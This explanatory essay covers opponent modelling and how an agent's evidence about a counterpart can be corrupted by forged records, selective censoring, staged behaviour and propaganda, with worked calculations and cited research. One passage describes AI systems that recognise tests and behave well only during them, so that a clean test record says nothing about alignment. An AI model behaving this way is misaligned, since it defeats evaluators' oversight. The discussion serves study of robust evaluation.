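# Manipulating the samples from which an agent learns its opponents

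## Learning an opponent from samples, and how the samples can be corrupted

Opponent modelling is the practice of predicting how another agent will act from evidence about its behaviour. The agent making the prediction may be a person, a firm or a computer program. Each piece of evidence is a sample, such as a move in a game, a rating on a marketplace, an entry in a stored dataset or a test run of a copy of the other agent's software. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model of this kind as a function that takes some part of the interaction history and returns a prediction, such as the other agent's next action or current goal. The word "opponent" comes from chess and similar games, where much of the early work took place, but it covers any counterpart whose interests may differ from the agent's own, including a possible business partner.

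An agent can also act without a model of its opponent. For a long time, most chess programs chose the best move against a flawless opponent. Albrecht and Stone recount how researchers then noticed that real players have weaknesses, and that a program that knew them could do better than worst-case play. However, such a program's choices depend on its evidence about the opponent, which someone else may have influenced.

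### From samples to a choice

Suppose that a counterpart offers an agent a deal, and the agent must choose Trust or Refuse. Trust pays +1 if the counterpart honours the deal and -2 if it betrays the agent. Refuse pays 0 in either case. If the agent believes that the counterpart will honour the deal with probability p, the expected payoff of Trust is

p × 1 + (1 - p) × (-2) = 3p - 2

which is above zero only when p is greater than 2/3. Now suppose that the genuine record holds 100 past deals, and that the counterpart honoured 50 of them. At that rate Trust loses 0.5 per deal on average, so the right choice is Refuse. Against a counterpart that honours 90% of its deals Trust would earn 0.7, and an agent that refuses everybody never collects it.

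The simplest learner samples the opponent's actions and counts how often each one occurs. It takes these frequencies as its belief about the opponent and plays a best response, the action with the highest expected payoff under that belief. Game theorists call this procedure "fictitious play" and have studied it since Brown's work of 1951. The observed frequencies are the maximum-likelihood estimate of the opponent's action probabilities if the opponent draws every action from one fixed distribution. Some later methods relax this assumption by counting frequencies separately for each situation, and others give recent actions more weight in case the opponent changes.

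The estimate and the response can fail separately. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) examines them separately for language-model agents in a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two possible actions, where the seeker wins by matching the opponent's action and the hider wins by avoiding it. Each round, the agent reads the history, forecasts the opponent's next action, works out the best response, acts and collects a payoff, and the round is added to the history. When the researchers told GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, what its opponent actually believed, its agreement with the best action rose from 66.7% to 96.3% of 54 decisions. The test covered only six matches, but it suggests that much of the error comes from the forecast, which is the part that corrupted samples affect first.

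Many agents have only a few samples to learn from. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2022) point out in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* that precise information about how a whole population behaves is often difficult or costly to get. Economists model this with k-sampling, in which an agent observes the actions of k randomly drawn members of a population, assumes the whole population plays each action as often as the sample does, and best-responds to those frequencies. In *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, Osawa (2026) specifies that the counts follow a multinomial distribution with the true shares as its probabilities, and that the agent estimates each share as its count divided by k.

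With only two actions, the number of honoured deals in a sample follows a binomial distribution. Suppose the true honour rate is 50%. An agent that draws five deals trusts if at least four were honoured, which happens by luck with probability 6/32, or about 19%. An agent that draws 20 deals needs at least 14 honoured deals, and the probability falls to about 6%. With 100 draws it needs at least 67, and the probability is below 0.05%.

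This error comes from sampling alone, without any interference. The standard deviation of the estimate shrinks with the square root of the sample size, from about 22 percentage points at five draws to 5 points at 100. A prior belief dampens this variation further. *Strategic Inference with a Single Private Sample* (Miehling, Dong and colleagues, 2019) models an attacker who sees one draw from an uncertain target and updates a beta distribution, a standard way to express belief about an unknown probability. If the prior has weight α on success and β on failure, one success moves the expected rate to (α + 1)/(α + β + 1). In the deal, an agent with no initial leaning (α = β = 1) starts at 1/2, and one honoured deal raises its estimate to 2/3, where Trust and Refuse are equally good. A second raises it to 3/4, so the agent trusts.

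Honest sampling errors do not always average out harmlessly. Osawa shows that when agents choose somewhat randomly and their samples are large but finite, sampling error makes them more likely to choose actions whose estimated payoffs vary more than those of the alternatives. Arigapudi and colleagues find a larger effect in a model of house buyers and sellers, who either insist on a good price or give way. Most earlier models predict a convention in which one side always insists and the other always gives way. But if a small share ε of one side departs from the convention, a newcomer who samples k of them meets a deviant with probability of about kε, and if the sample is small, that one observation can change what the newcomer does. For some combinations of sample sizes and payoffs, the convention breaks down and the market settles in a state where bargaining frequently fails.

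### Where samples come from, and who can tamper with them

An agent's own encounters are the hardest samples to forge, because the agent was there. The opponent can still corrupt them by choosing how to act while the agent is watching. These encounters are also scarce, and the agent's choices limit them further. For example, an agent that refuses a deal never finds out whether the opponent would have honoured it.

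Other people's reports are more plentiful and much easier to corrupt. Anyone allowed to submit a report can submit a false one, one party can run many seemingly independent accounts (Sybil identities), and a platform's operator can decide which reports to display. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registries in which AI agents list themselves and receive feedback. According to *AgentValve* (2026), its contracts have been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) documents that the reputation contract enforces one integrity rule, which prevents an agent's registered owner or operator from rating it. They can get around the rule by using a second account. The specification warns that unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks and leaves the filtering to outside reputation services, but as of June 2026 the layer that was supposed to rate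 the reviewers did not exist.

An agent that learns from a stored dataset depends on whoever contributed, kept and selected the records. In *Offline Equilibrium Finding* (2022), the agent has a fixed dataset of past interactions and no accurate simulator to check it against. *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (2024) states that such a learner assumes that the dataset covers the game fully and that sampling from it is equivalent to sampling from live play under the strategy that produced it. A dataset can violate the second assumption even if every record in it is true.

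An agent can run simulations of its opponent when the opponent is a program. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example close to the deal above. Alice is thinking of handing $100,000 to an AI assistant from a company named Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000, and if it defects, Bobble takes everything. For $7,000, Alice can run the assistant in a sandbox first to see what it will do. Without this option, Bobble very probably defects and Alice walks away in every equilibrium. With it, there is also an equilibrium in which Bobble defects only 7% of the time and Alice pays for the simulation in five cases out of six.

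That result holds only if the assistant does not learn that it is in a simulation or cannot react if it does. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) similarly assumes that the agent cannot tell the simulation from reality. An owner can also hand over code that differs from the version that will run later. Even when the owner acts in good faith, a simulation may mislead because the program may use randomness that the simulator cannot predict. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) studies this case, in which a simulated run gives one sample of the program's behaviour, much as a real encounter does.

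### Planted samples, shifted sampling and staged behaviour

A planted sample is one that an adversary has added or altered and that does not record the opponent's real behaviour. In the example, a friend of the counterpart files glowing reports about deals that never took place, or changes the record of a betrayal to show an honoured deal. Machine-learning security researchers call this data poisoning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples.

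When the sampling distribution is shifted, the samples the agent sees are genuine but no longer represent the opponent's behaviour. For example, somebody may have hidden betrayals from a record of deals, even though every deal left in the record took place and every outcome is correct. Statisticians also distinguish between removing samples and adding them. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) considers adversaries that corrupt a sample of n points with a budget η. An additive adversary may add up to nη/(1 - η) points of its choice, so that its points make up at most a share η of the enlarged sample. A subtractive adversary may remove up to ηn points. A "nasty noise" adversary may change up to ηn points, which amounts to removing some and adding others in their place.

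Removing samples misleads an agent when the removal is selective. If someone deletes records at random, the agent has fewer samples, but they are still representative. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) distinguishes its two models by whether the adversary inspects the values before discarding any, and the adversary that does is more harmful. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes subtractive contamination as selective censoring, in which the learner receives genuine draws conditional on some event. The probability of that event must be at least 1/(1 + ε), which limits how much the censor can hide. The same bias can arise without a censor, for example when satisfied customers write reviews more often than cheated ones.

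An opponent stages behaviour when it takes real actions in order to be observed and to mislead the learner about what it will do later. For example, it might honour a run of small deals to build a record, then betray the agent on a large one. The record is accurate and complete. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) collects cases from outside games, such as the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a low-emission mode. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing, but a later firmware update made them reject the cartridges.

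The same paper gives a calculation showing how much depends on the assumption that observed behaviour carries over. A company gives even odds that its AI system is misaligned, and supposes that a misaligned system would misbehave on each task independently with probability 1%. The system passes 1,000 tests without a fault. A misaligned system would do this with probability 0.99 to the power 1,000, so the odds of misalignment drop below 1 in 20,000. But a system that recognises tests and behaves well in all of them is certain to pass. If every misaligned system does this, the clean record is no evidence and the odds stay even.

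An opponent can stage more elaborate deceptions than behaving well and then betraying the learner. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) analyses misleading play over many rounds against count-based learners, whose choices depend only on how often the opponent has played each action. A strategic opponent can also exploit the limits of a learner's method. In *Machine Learning for Strategic Inference*, Cho and Libgober (2021) build on Rubinstein's 1993 result about buyers who can only follow a rule with a single price threshold. A seller who knows this can randomise its prices so that these buyers choose wrongly, without altering any data. Cho and Libgober also show that an algorithm can approximate the rational choice by combining many such simple rules, provided that the best of them reliably beats a random guess.

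| | Does each sample record genuine behaviour? | Do the samples represent past behaviour? | Is past behaviour a guide to later behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sampling error | Yes | Roughly, and better as the sample grows | Yes |
| Planted samples | No | No | Yes |
| Shifted sampling distribution | Yes | No | Yes |
| Staged behaviour | Yes | Yes | No |

More samples reduce random error, but they do little against a manipulator who plants or hides a constant share of the records, because the bias remains while the agent grows more confident. Verifying that each record is authentic exposes planted samples, but not a biased selection of authentic records or behavior staged for the agent to observe. One party may well combine these forms of manipulation.

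### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorem can limit how much an adversary with a given budget can distort an estimate. The limit holds wherever the theorem's assumptions hold, but a real marketplace may not meet them. In their paper on testing, Kovařík and colleagues defend even very simple models because explicit assumptions are easier to challenge. For example, their figure of 1 in 20,000 is calculated correctly but assumes a fixed 1% rate, so a reader who rejects that rate can reject the conclusion.

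In a simulation, the experimenter writes the opponent and therefore knows its true action probabilities. The experimenter can also measure a manipulation's effect by running the same agent with and without it. Xie and colleagues could score forecasts against the simulator's probabilities, which no observer of a real market can do. However, they used a game with two actions and programmed opponents, so the effects they measured may not be the same size in other settings.

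Field records show what people and programs do when something is at stake, but they rarely show what ratings a seller would have had, or what deals a buyer would have made, without the manipulation. Even the manipulation may be hard to identify. *AgentValve* cites a finding that feedback in the deployed ERC-8004 registries rarely comes with declared evidence of an underlying interaction. An analyst can count the ratings that lack such evidence, but cannot tell from the registry alone how many of them are false, let alone what buyers would have done without the false ones.

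## What theory says about added samples

An adversary can add records to a file without access to the genuine ones, so adding records is the easiest form of corruption to carry out. If the agent counts records and plays a best response to their frequencies, a short calculation gives an upper bound on the damage.

### The most that k added records can cost

Suppose an agent holds n genuine records and an adversary adds k more. The agent chooses the action that would have earned the most across all n + k records. Call an action right if it would have earned the most on the genuine records alone, and suppose the added records lead the agent to choose a wrong one.

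For each record, take the wrong action's payoff against the recorded move and subtract the right action's payoff. Over the genuine records these differences sum to -nL, where L is the average loss per encounter from playing the wrong action. Each added record contributes at most D, the largest advantage that the wrong action has over the right one against any single move. The agent picks the wrong action only if the sum over the whole file is at least zero, so -nL + kD ≥ 0, and therefore

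L ≤ (k/n) × D

The bound holds for any number of actions and any records the adversary chooses. It applies to the loss on the genuine sample, so ordinary sampling error is additional.

In the earlier deal, where Trust pays +1 or -2 and Refuse pays 0, the genuine file contains 50 honoured deals and 50 betrayals, so trusting every time would have earned 50 - 100 = -50. Each forged "honoured" record raises this total by 1. Fifty forged records make Trust tie with Refuse, and the 51st makes the agent choose Trust. The file then contains 101 honoured deals out of 151. The agent now loses 0.5 per deal. D is 1 here, so the bound on this loss is 0.51.

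An adversary who can rewrite records needs to change only 17. Changing a betrayal into an honoured deal replaces a -2 with a +1, which raises the total by 3, so 17 changes bring it from -50 to +1.

Keeping the agent away from a good partner takes fewer forged samples than luring it to a bad one. If an honoured deal earns 1 and a betrayal loses 2, trusting a counterpart that honoured 90 of 100 deals would have earned 90 - 20 = 70. Each forged betrayal lowers that total by 2, so 36 of them make the agent refuse to deal, and it then forgoes an average of 0.7 per deal.

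The bound also implies that causing a loss of L takes at least nL/D forgeries. A close decision can be flipped with few forgeries, but flipping it does little harm. If the counterpart honoured 66 of 100 deals, three forged records are enough, and the agent loses only 0.02 per deal on the genuine sample. Chance variation in the genuine sample can also reduce the number of forgeries needed to cause a serious mistake. A counterpart whose true rate is 50% will sometimes have honoured 60 of its 100 recorded deals, and 21 forgeries then lead the agent to a choice with a true expected loss of 0.5 per deal.

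Learning theorists have found a similar gap between adding and replacing in the more general problem of classifying new cases from labelled examples. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two adversaries. Under "malicious noise", the adversary may overwrite a share η of the examples, but chance decides which ones. Under "nasty noise", it sees the whole dataset and chooses which ones to overwrite. With a deterministic decision rule, the best error a learner can guarantee is η/(1 - η) against malicious noise and 2η against nasty noise, or about 11% and 20% when η is 10%. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* shows that malicious noise is equivalent to additive corruption, in which the adversary adds samples. The ratio between replacing and adding is close to two here. In the deal it is three, because a betrayal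 loses twice as much as an honoured deal earns, and it would be exactly two if the stakes were equal.

A fixed number of forged records has less effect when the file contains more genuine ones. Adding 60 forged records to a file of 100 genuine ones is more than enough to change the agent's choice. In a file of 1,000 genuine records with the same 50% honour rate, those 60 raise the apparent rate only to 560 out of 1,060, or 53%, and the agent still refuses. The adversary would need to add 501 forged records to change that decision.

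### When the planted share stays constant

An adversary whose forgeries cost next to nothing can keep pace with the genuine records. Statisticians usually describe this situation with a model that Huber introduced in 1964, which *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) calls the standard way of thinking about contamination. Each record comes with probability 1 - ε from the distribution P that the agent wants to learn, and with probability ε from some other distribution Q, about which the agent knows nothing. The file as a whole then follows

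(1 - ε)P + εQ

If k of the n + k records are planted, ε is k/(n + k), and ε/(1 - ε) equals k/n, the factor in the bound above.

In *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) derive the smallest worst-case error any estimator can achieve. Up to a constant, the square of that error is the larger of the usual sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate, and ε², which does not depend on the amount of data. They measure error by total variation distance, which for a yes/no record is the difference between the estimated and true honour rates.

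The error cannot fall below a certain level because different true honour rates can produce the same file. Suppose 10% of the records are forged. If the true honour rate is 50% and every forgery reads "honoured", the file shows 0.9 × 50% + 10% = 55%. If the true rate is 61.1% and every forgery reads "betrayed", the file also shows 0.9 × 61.1% = 55%. With a million records, the agent can estimate the 55% to within a small fraction of a percentage point, but it still cannot tell which of the two counterparts it faces.

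The floor matters only when the decision is close. An agent that knows at most 10% of its records are forgeries can safely refuse when the file shows less than 60% honoured, and safely trust when it shows more than 70%. Between those figures, the true rate could lie on either side of the two-thirds threshold, and more records from the same source will not settle it. This range widens as ε grows. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) points out that useful estimation becomes impossible when ε reaches one half, because the adversary can supply a false distribution that is as well represented as the real one.

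### Why discarding outliers fails on yes/no records

The usual remedy for bad data is to limit the influence of extreme values. This works well for quantities such as prices, where a single extreme figure can shift an average by any amount. Yes/no records contain no extreme values, and a forged "honoured" is identical to a genuine one, so the agent cannot tell which entries are forged.

Trimming can even make the agent's estimate worse. The corrupted file has 151 records, 101 marked "honoured" and 50 marked "betrayed". If the agent sorts them and drops the 15 highest and 15 lowest, 86 honoured deals out of 121 remain, and the apparent honour rate rises from 67% to 71%. An agent that treats the less common outcome as suspicious would throw out the betrayals, all of which are genuine.

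Outlier detection regains some of its effectiveness if the agent knows which records came from the same source. Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, give the example of three equally large batches of records, one of which an adversary controls. The agent can average the two batches that agree most closely. If the batches are large, this average is close to the true distribution, because the adversary's batch can only be in the closest pair if it resembles an honest one.

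The same idea works with many sources. Suppose each source supplies 100 records about a counterpart whose true rate is 50%. Honest sources will typically differ from that rate by about 5 percentage points by chance. A dishonest source that claims 100% is easy to spot, so one that wants to avoid detection has to stay close to the honest range. If 10% of the sources each shift their records by 5 points in the same direction, the overall average moves by half a point. The same number of forged records could move it by 5 points if records weren't grouped by source. Qiao and Valiant prove that the unavoidable error falls with the square root of the number of records per source. Jain and Orlitsky give a fast algorithm that comes close to this limit, and in their simulations it did nearly as well as an estimator given the list of corrupt sources.

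These results assume that only a limited share of sources are dishonest. A forger can break this assumption with Sybil identities, by opening enough accounts to outnumber the honest sources, and Qiao and Valiant's impossibility result then applies. If honest reviewers write only one or two records each, a forger who files one record per account also leaves the agent with no batches to compare.

### Discounting evidence that could be forged

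A Bayesian agent, which updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, can weight every record according to the chance of forgery without deciding which records are forged. Suppose that honest counterparts honour 90% of deals and dishonest ones 50%. If all records are genuine, an "honoured" record is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely for an honest counterpart as for a dishonest one, so it multiplies the odds of honesty by 1.8. If a forger replaces a random half of all records with "honoured", the record appears with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.95 for an honest counterpart and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75 for a dishonest one, and the ratio drops to about 1.27.

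A recorded betrayal is as strong a piece of evidence as it would be without forgery, because nobody forges betrayals in this example. In the contaminated file, its probability is 0.05 for an honest counterpart and 0.25 for a dishonest one, which is still 5 to 1 against honesty. It takes three honoured records to outweigh one betrayal in a clean file and seven in the contaminated file.

Huber's own test for deciding between two known distributions has a similar effect. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the test multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the records but clips each ratio at an upper and a lower limit, so no single record can count for too much. The limits depend on ε, as does the Bayesian discount, so both methods need a value for the forgery rate.

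Chen and colleagues note that nobody can estimate the rate of forgery from the file when the forger's distribution is unknown. In the deal example, a file with 95% honoured deals could come from an honest counterpart if half of the records are forged, or from a dishonest one if 90% are. An agent that is unsure of the rate can spread its belief over several values, but its conclusion will then depend on that initial spread no matter how many records arrive.

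A wrong guess about the forgery rate can convince the agent that a dishonest counterpart is honest. Suppose the agent assumes a 10% forgery rate, but the forger replaces 60% of the records about a dishonest counterpart. About 80% of the records will then show honoured deals. The agent counts each honoured deal as 1.65 to 1 (0.91/0.55) in favour of honesty and each betrayal as 5 to 1 against. After 100 typical records, it has multiplied the odds of honesty by more than 3,000.

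Random errors are easier to handle than those of a forger, who has no reason to flip labels at random. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys the case where each label flips with a fixed probability below one half. Such flips do not change which candidate rule has the lowest expected error, and a learner can estimate an upper bound on the flip probability from the data.

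An agent can avoid estimating ε, but it must still assume a limit on it. Chen and colleagues analyse a test that picks whichever of two candidate distributions is closer to the observed frequencies. The test does not use ε, but their guarantee requires the candidates to differ by more than 2ε. For honour rates of 90% and 50%, the forged share must therefore stay below 20%. If 5% of 200 records are forged, the guarantee limits the combined probability of the two possible errors to 0.05%. An agent can use this test if it has reason to think that forgeries are fairly rare, but with many open registries it has no such reason.

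Bayesian discounting also goes wrong if the agent treats the records as independent when one party controls them. If each honoured record multiplies the odds of honesty by 1.27, ten independent ones multiply them by nearly 11. But if all ten come from accounts that may have a single owner, with an even chance that the owner forged all of them or none, an honest counterpart has ten honoured records with probability 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5, or 0.67, and a dishonest one with probability 0.50. Together, the ten records then multiply the odds by only 1.35.

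Under these assumptions, a longer perfect record can be weaker evidence. The ratio peaks at about 1.56 with four records, then falls to almost exactly 1 at 100. Even an honest counterpart would very probably have broken a deal by then, so a perfect record of that length mainly indicates forgery. An agent that takes the same 100 accounts for separate people would be nearly certain that the counterpart is honest.

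### The price of believing nobody

An agent could avoid all these calculations by ignoring any evidence that someone might have forged. Users of the forum LessWrong have debated how far to go in this direction. *Desiderata for an Adversarial Prior* asks what initial beliefs an agent should have when the other side may be trying to exploit it. The motivating case is "Pascal's mugging", where a stranger promises so vast a reward that even a tiny chance of honesty seems to justify paying. The author wants a prior that reduces to an ordinary one when nobody is manipulating the agent, and that penalises an attack more heavily the less intelligent the attacker is, but accepts that an attack by a vastly more intelligent adversary would look just like an honest offer.

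One reply was that a sufficiently general prior already includes hypotheses about adversaries, and its real defect is that nobody can compute it. Another suggestion was to make a bet's prior probability inversely proportional to its promised value. A stranger who promises a thousand times as much is then a thousand times less credible and gains nothing by exaggerating. But this rule also makes the agent undervalue large opportunities that are real.

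The debate also covered a stricter principle, that an ideal agent never rewards anyone for lying to it. If the agent cannot tell true claims from false ones, it can follow this principle only by never acting on such claims, which leaves honest people no way to convince it. Suppose that 80% of counterparts honour 90% of deals, that the rest honour 50%, and that the agent cannot tell them apart. It gains an average of 0.7 per deal with the first group and loses an average of 0.5 per deal with the second, so trusting everybody earns 0.8 × 0.7 - 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.46 per deal. Refusing everybody earns nothing, because it avoids the 0.10 loss to dishonest counterparts but also gives up the 0.56 gain from honest ones.

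It makes more sense to choose the level of trust that minimizes the total losses from believing liars and rejecting honest people, even though some liars will then gain. The agent has to find this level largely by itself. Anyone who advises it to be more trusting may benefit if it is, so it should accept only arguments it can check.

This argument refutes the absolute rule, but the figure of 0.46 depends on a fixed mix of counterparts. A reputation for trusting people attracts liars, and once fewer than 5 in 12 counterparts are honest, trusting everybody loses money. An agent that deals with the same market repeatedly has to account for the liars its own policy will attract, and theory offers little help in predicting how many. *Paranoia*, a guide on the same forum, describes a hypothetical market with dishonest used-car dealers, dishonest inspectors and dishonest agencies that rate the inspectors.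 The guide offers no clear general solution for cases where capable adversaries predict how a person weighs evidence and tailor the information they supply.

### Planting signals at one remove

Dishonest inspectors are a problem because people often learn from somebody else's conclusion without seeing the records behind it. A manipulator can therefore influence an agent without sending it anything. *When is Society Susceptible to Manipulation?* (Mostagir, Ozdaglar and Siderius) models this with a network of agents who want to learn which of two states is true, such as whether a vaccine is safe or risky.

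Each agent receives a stream of genuine news items, each of which points to the true state with a probability of at least one half. A principal, such as a firm or a government, may be truthful, in which case it does nothing, or strategic. A strategic principal pays a fixed cost for each agent it targets and mixes its own items into that agent's news, all pointing to the state it wants people to believe in. The targeted agents cannot tell these items from genuine ones. At the end, every agent acts on its belief. In this model, an agent is manipulated if it acts correctly under a truthful principal but wrongly under a strategic one.

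The network contains two kinds of learner. Bayesian agents know the network's structure and how accurate everybody's news is, and they allow for the possibility of a strategic principal. DeGroot agents take all news at face value. At short intervals, each DeGroot agent sets its belief to a weighted average of what its own news suggests and what its neighbours currently believe.

Given enough time, the principal never manipulates a Bayesian agent. These agents work out the true state and then hold to it, which pulls their neighbours towards the truth. A DeGroot agent ends up with a belief in the false state that depends on how much weight reaches it, through every chain of listening, from agents whose news the principal has corrupted. In matrix form the final beliefs are

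π = (I - A)⁻¹(γ ⊗ θ)

where A holds the weights that agents put on each other, θ holds the weights that they put on their own news, and γ is 1 for each DeGroot agent that the principal targets and 0 for everyone else. The product γ ⊗ θ multiplies the two entry by entry, and the inverse adds up the influence that travels along chains of every length.

A ring of n agents shows how the false belief spreads. Each agent listens to one neighbour and puts a weight of 1/(n + 1) on its own news. A small group of Bayesians sits together at the start. If the principal targets everyone after them, the DeGroot agent τ places along the ring believes in the false state with strength 1 - (n/(n + 1))^τ. This strength is close to zero near the Bayesians and passes one half about 69% of the way round a large ring. If agents act on whichever state they find more likely, the remaining 31% act wrongly. The principal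 can get the same result by targeting only the first 86% of the ring. The last 14% then receive only genuine news but still choose wrongly, because the opinions they hear outweigh it.

More connections help protect a network. When everybody listens equally to everybody else, a single Bayesian is enough to prevent manipulation in this version of the game, however large the population. The weight that people give to their own news also matters, and Mostagir and colleagues find that societies are most vulnerable when this weight is intermediate. Manipulation is hardest when everyone nearly ignores the news and relies on a network with at least one Bayesian in it. It is also fairly hard when people rely almost entirely on their own news, since the principal must then pay to reach each of them directly.

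They then apply the model to a real advice network of 144 people in an Indian village. The data do not identify any Bayesians, so the researchers placed one themselves. When the Bayesian is in a well-connected position with seven links, the principal has no profitable strategy. When the Bayesian is in a marginal position with two links, the principal targets 67 people and manipulates all but three of the population, including more than 70 who received no planted items. These results are calculated rather than observed, and they assume that every villager puts the same small weight on their own news.

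The Bayesians are immune because, in the model, they understand the whole network, know the accuracy of every source and have unlimited time. An agent faced with a file that records 95% of deals as honoured, and with an unknown forgery rate, has no comparable knowledge, and Bayesian updating alone will not supply it. Few real people may be Bayesian learners in any case. Mostagir and colleagues cite experiments by Chandrasekhar and others in which about 10% of Indian villagers and roughly half of a group of college students learned in a way consistent with Bayesian updating.

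Mostagir and colleagues point out that the principal could send true stories, chosen to leave a false impression, rather than invented ones. Their model treats both the same way.

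## What theory says about selective sampling

True records can mislead an agent as badly as forged ones if someone with a stake in its decision chooses which ones it sees. Take the counterpart that honours half its deals, and suppose that a website displays every honoured deal but displays each betrayal only with probability s. Out of 100 deals, the agent sees 50 honoured ones and about 50s betrayals, so the visible honour rate is

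50/(50 + 50s) = 1/(1 + s)

Trust looks worthwhile when this rate is above 2/3, which happens when s is below 1/2. At s = 0.4, the agent sees 50 honoured deals and about 20 betrayals. The visible rate is 71%, so the agent expects to gain 0.14 per deal but loses an average of 0.5. A much worse counterpart, which honours only 20 of 100 deals, also shows a rate of 71% if the website displays eight of its 80 betrayals.

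Collecting more records from the same website makes the mistake more likely. At s = 0.4, an agent with 70 visible records has about an 82% chance of seeing a rate above two-thirds, and with 700 the chance is above 99%. A fixed number of planted samples loses its effect as genuine ones accumulate, but the filter keeps hiding 60% of new betrayals.

Hiding a record also does more damage than adding one. If the agent has 50 honoured deals and 50 betrayals on file, an adversary can make it choose Trust by hiding 26 betrayals, but would have to forge 51 honoured deals to get the same result.

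An agent that knows s can correct for the filter. The visible odds of an honoured deal are 50 to 20, or 2.5. Multiplying them by 0.4 gives even odds, the true rate of 50%. But the file contains no information about s. The visible rate of 71% could come from a counterpart that honours 71% of its deals if the website is unfiltered, 50% if s = 0.4, or 20% if s = 0.1.

### Selecting from other people's evidence

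A manipulator can select evidence without controlling a website, by repeating the genuine findings that suit it. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models how the American tobacco industry did this. In 1954 an industry committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised independent research favourable to smoking and questioned the rest.

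In the model, scientists compare an established treatment that works 50% of the time with a new one that works slightly more often. In each round, the scientists who favour the new treatment test it a number of times and share their results with colleagues. Policy makers, who run no tests, start out sceptical of the new treatment, listen to some of the scientists, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. A propagandist watches all the scientists and passes on to every policy maker only the studies in which the new treatment worked less than half the time.

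Small studies give the propagandist many misleading results to use. If the new treatment works 55% of the time and each study consists of ten trials, about 26% of honest studies point the wrong way by chance. Twenty scientists who all test it therefore produce about five misleading studies per round. In simulations with these figures, the scientists become almost certain that the new treatment is better, while the policy makers end up preferring the old one. With 100 trials per study, only about 13% of studies mislead, and with 1,000 trials fewer than 0.1% do. In the simulations, the propagandist's influence also shrinks as studies get larger, until it has almost no effect.

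The policy makers are misled because they treat each result from the propagandist as if nobody had selected it. They can also receive the same study twice, once from its author and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the propagandist became less effective, but their findings were otherwise similar.

They also simulate a propagandist that funds its own honest research and publishes only the studies that suit it. The propagandist does best by making each study as small as possible. A single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly favour the new treatment and would not serve its purpose. The propagandist can instead run 1,000 studies of one trial each, publish about 450 genuine failures and withhold the successes.

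Sharing other people's studies is cheaper because somebody else has already paid for them. The supply of studies also grows with the number of scientists, so a larger research community can leave policy makers with worse beliefs if each policy maker still listens to the same number of scientists. Weatherall and colleagues argue that outright fraud is riskier than selection and often less effective, since people may disregard research once they learn who paid for it or that it is false. However, they did not simulate fabrication, which has a clear advantage when there is no favourable evidence to select. For example, a counterpart that has never honoured a deal can still invent a record of honoured deals.

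Selection can distort beliefs even if nobody intends it to. In another version of the model, a journalist tries to be fair by reporting one study on each side in every round. Policy makers still move towards the truth, but for many settings much more slowly than when the journalist reports two studies at random. Balanced reporting did not improve their beliefs in any case the researchers examined.

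### When missing evidence counts as bad news

A more sophisticated agent would ask why it is seeing these records and not others. Economists have a classic argument that such an agent cannot be fooled. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) traces it to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. Suppose that a counterpart can either prove its true honour rate or stay silent, and that the agent knows the counterpart has this proof. A counterpart with the highest possible rate will disclose it. Silence then implies a lower rate, so a counterpart with the second-highest rate also gains by disclosing. The same reasoning applies to each lower rate, until only a counterpart with the lowest rate has nothing to gain by disclosing. The agent can therefore infer that a silent counterpart has the lowest rate.

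Dye pointed out in 1985 that this argument fails if the counterpart might have no proof to show, because the agent then cannot assume the worst about a silent counterpart. Suppose that all honour rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely, and that half of all counterparts have no proof. In equilibrium, counterparts with proof disclose rates above about 41% and hide lower ones, and the agent's best estimate for a silent counterpart is also about 41%. If 90% of counterparts have proof, silence is more suspicious and the cutoff drops to about 24%.

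Gao extends this analysis to senders with large datasets. The receiver can verify that each disclosed record is real but does not know how many the sender started with. The sender can drop any records and wants the receiver to believe that the state of the world is the best possible one. In the equilibrium that Gao studies, a sender with unfavourable data picks a better state and discloses a dataset that this state would naturally produce.

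In the deal, a dishonest counterpart that has honoured 50 deals and betrayed 50 might want to pass for one that honours 90%. It shows all 50 honoured deals and six of the betrayals, which looks like the complete record of an honest counterpart that has made 56 deals. Hiding all 50 betrayals would look more suspicious, because an honest counterpart with a 90% rate would very probably have broken at least one deal out of 50. The drawback of the imitation is that the file shrinks from 100 records to 56.

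The agent knows counterparts do this, so it discounts small files. Suppose a counterpart is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and equally likely to have made 56 deals or 100. An honest counterpart with 100 deals can show about 90 honoured ones, which no dishonest counterpart can match. But a file with 50 honoured deals and six betrayals could come from an honest counterpart with 56 deals or a dishonest one with 100. These are equally likely, so after seeing the file the agent still considers the counterpart equally likely to be honest or dishonest. The honest newcomer therefore loses some credibility to the dishonest counterpart with a long history.

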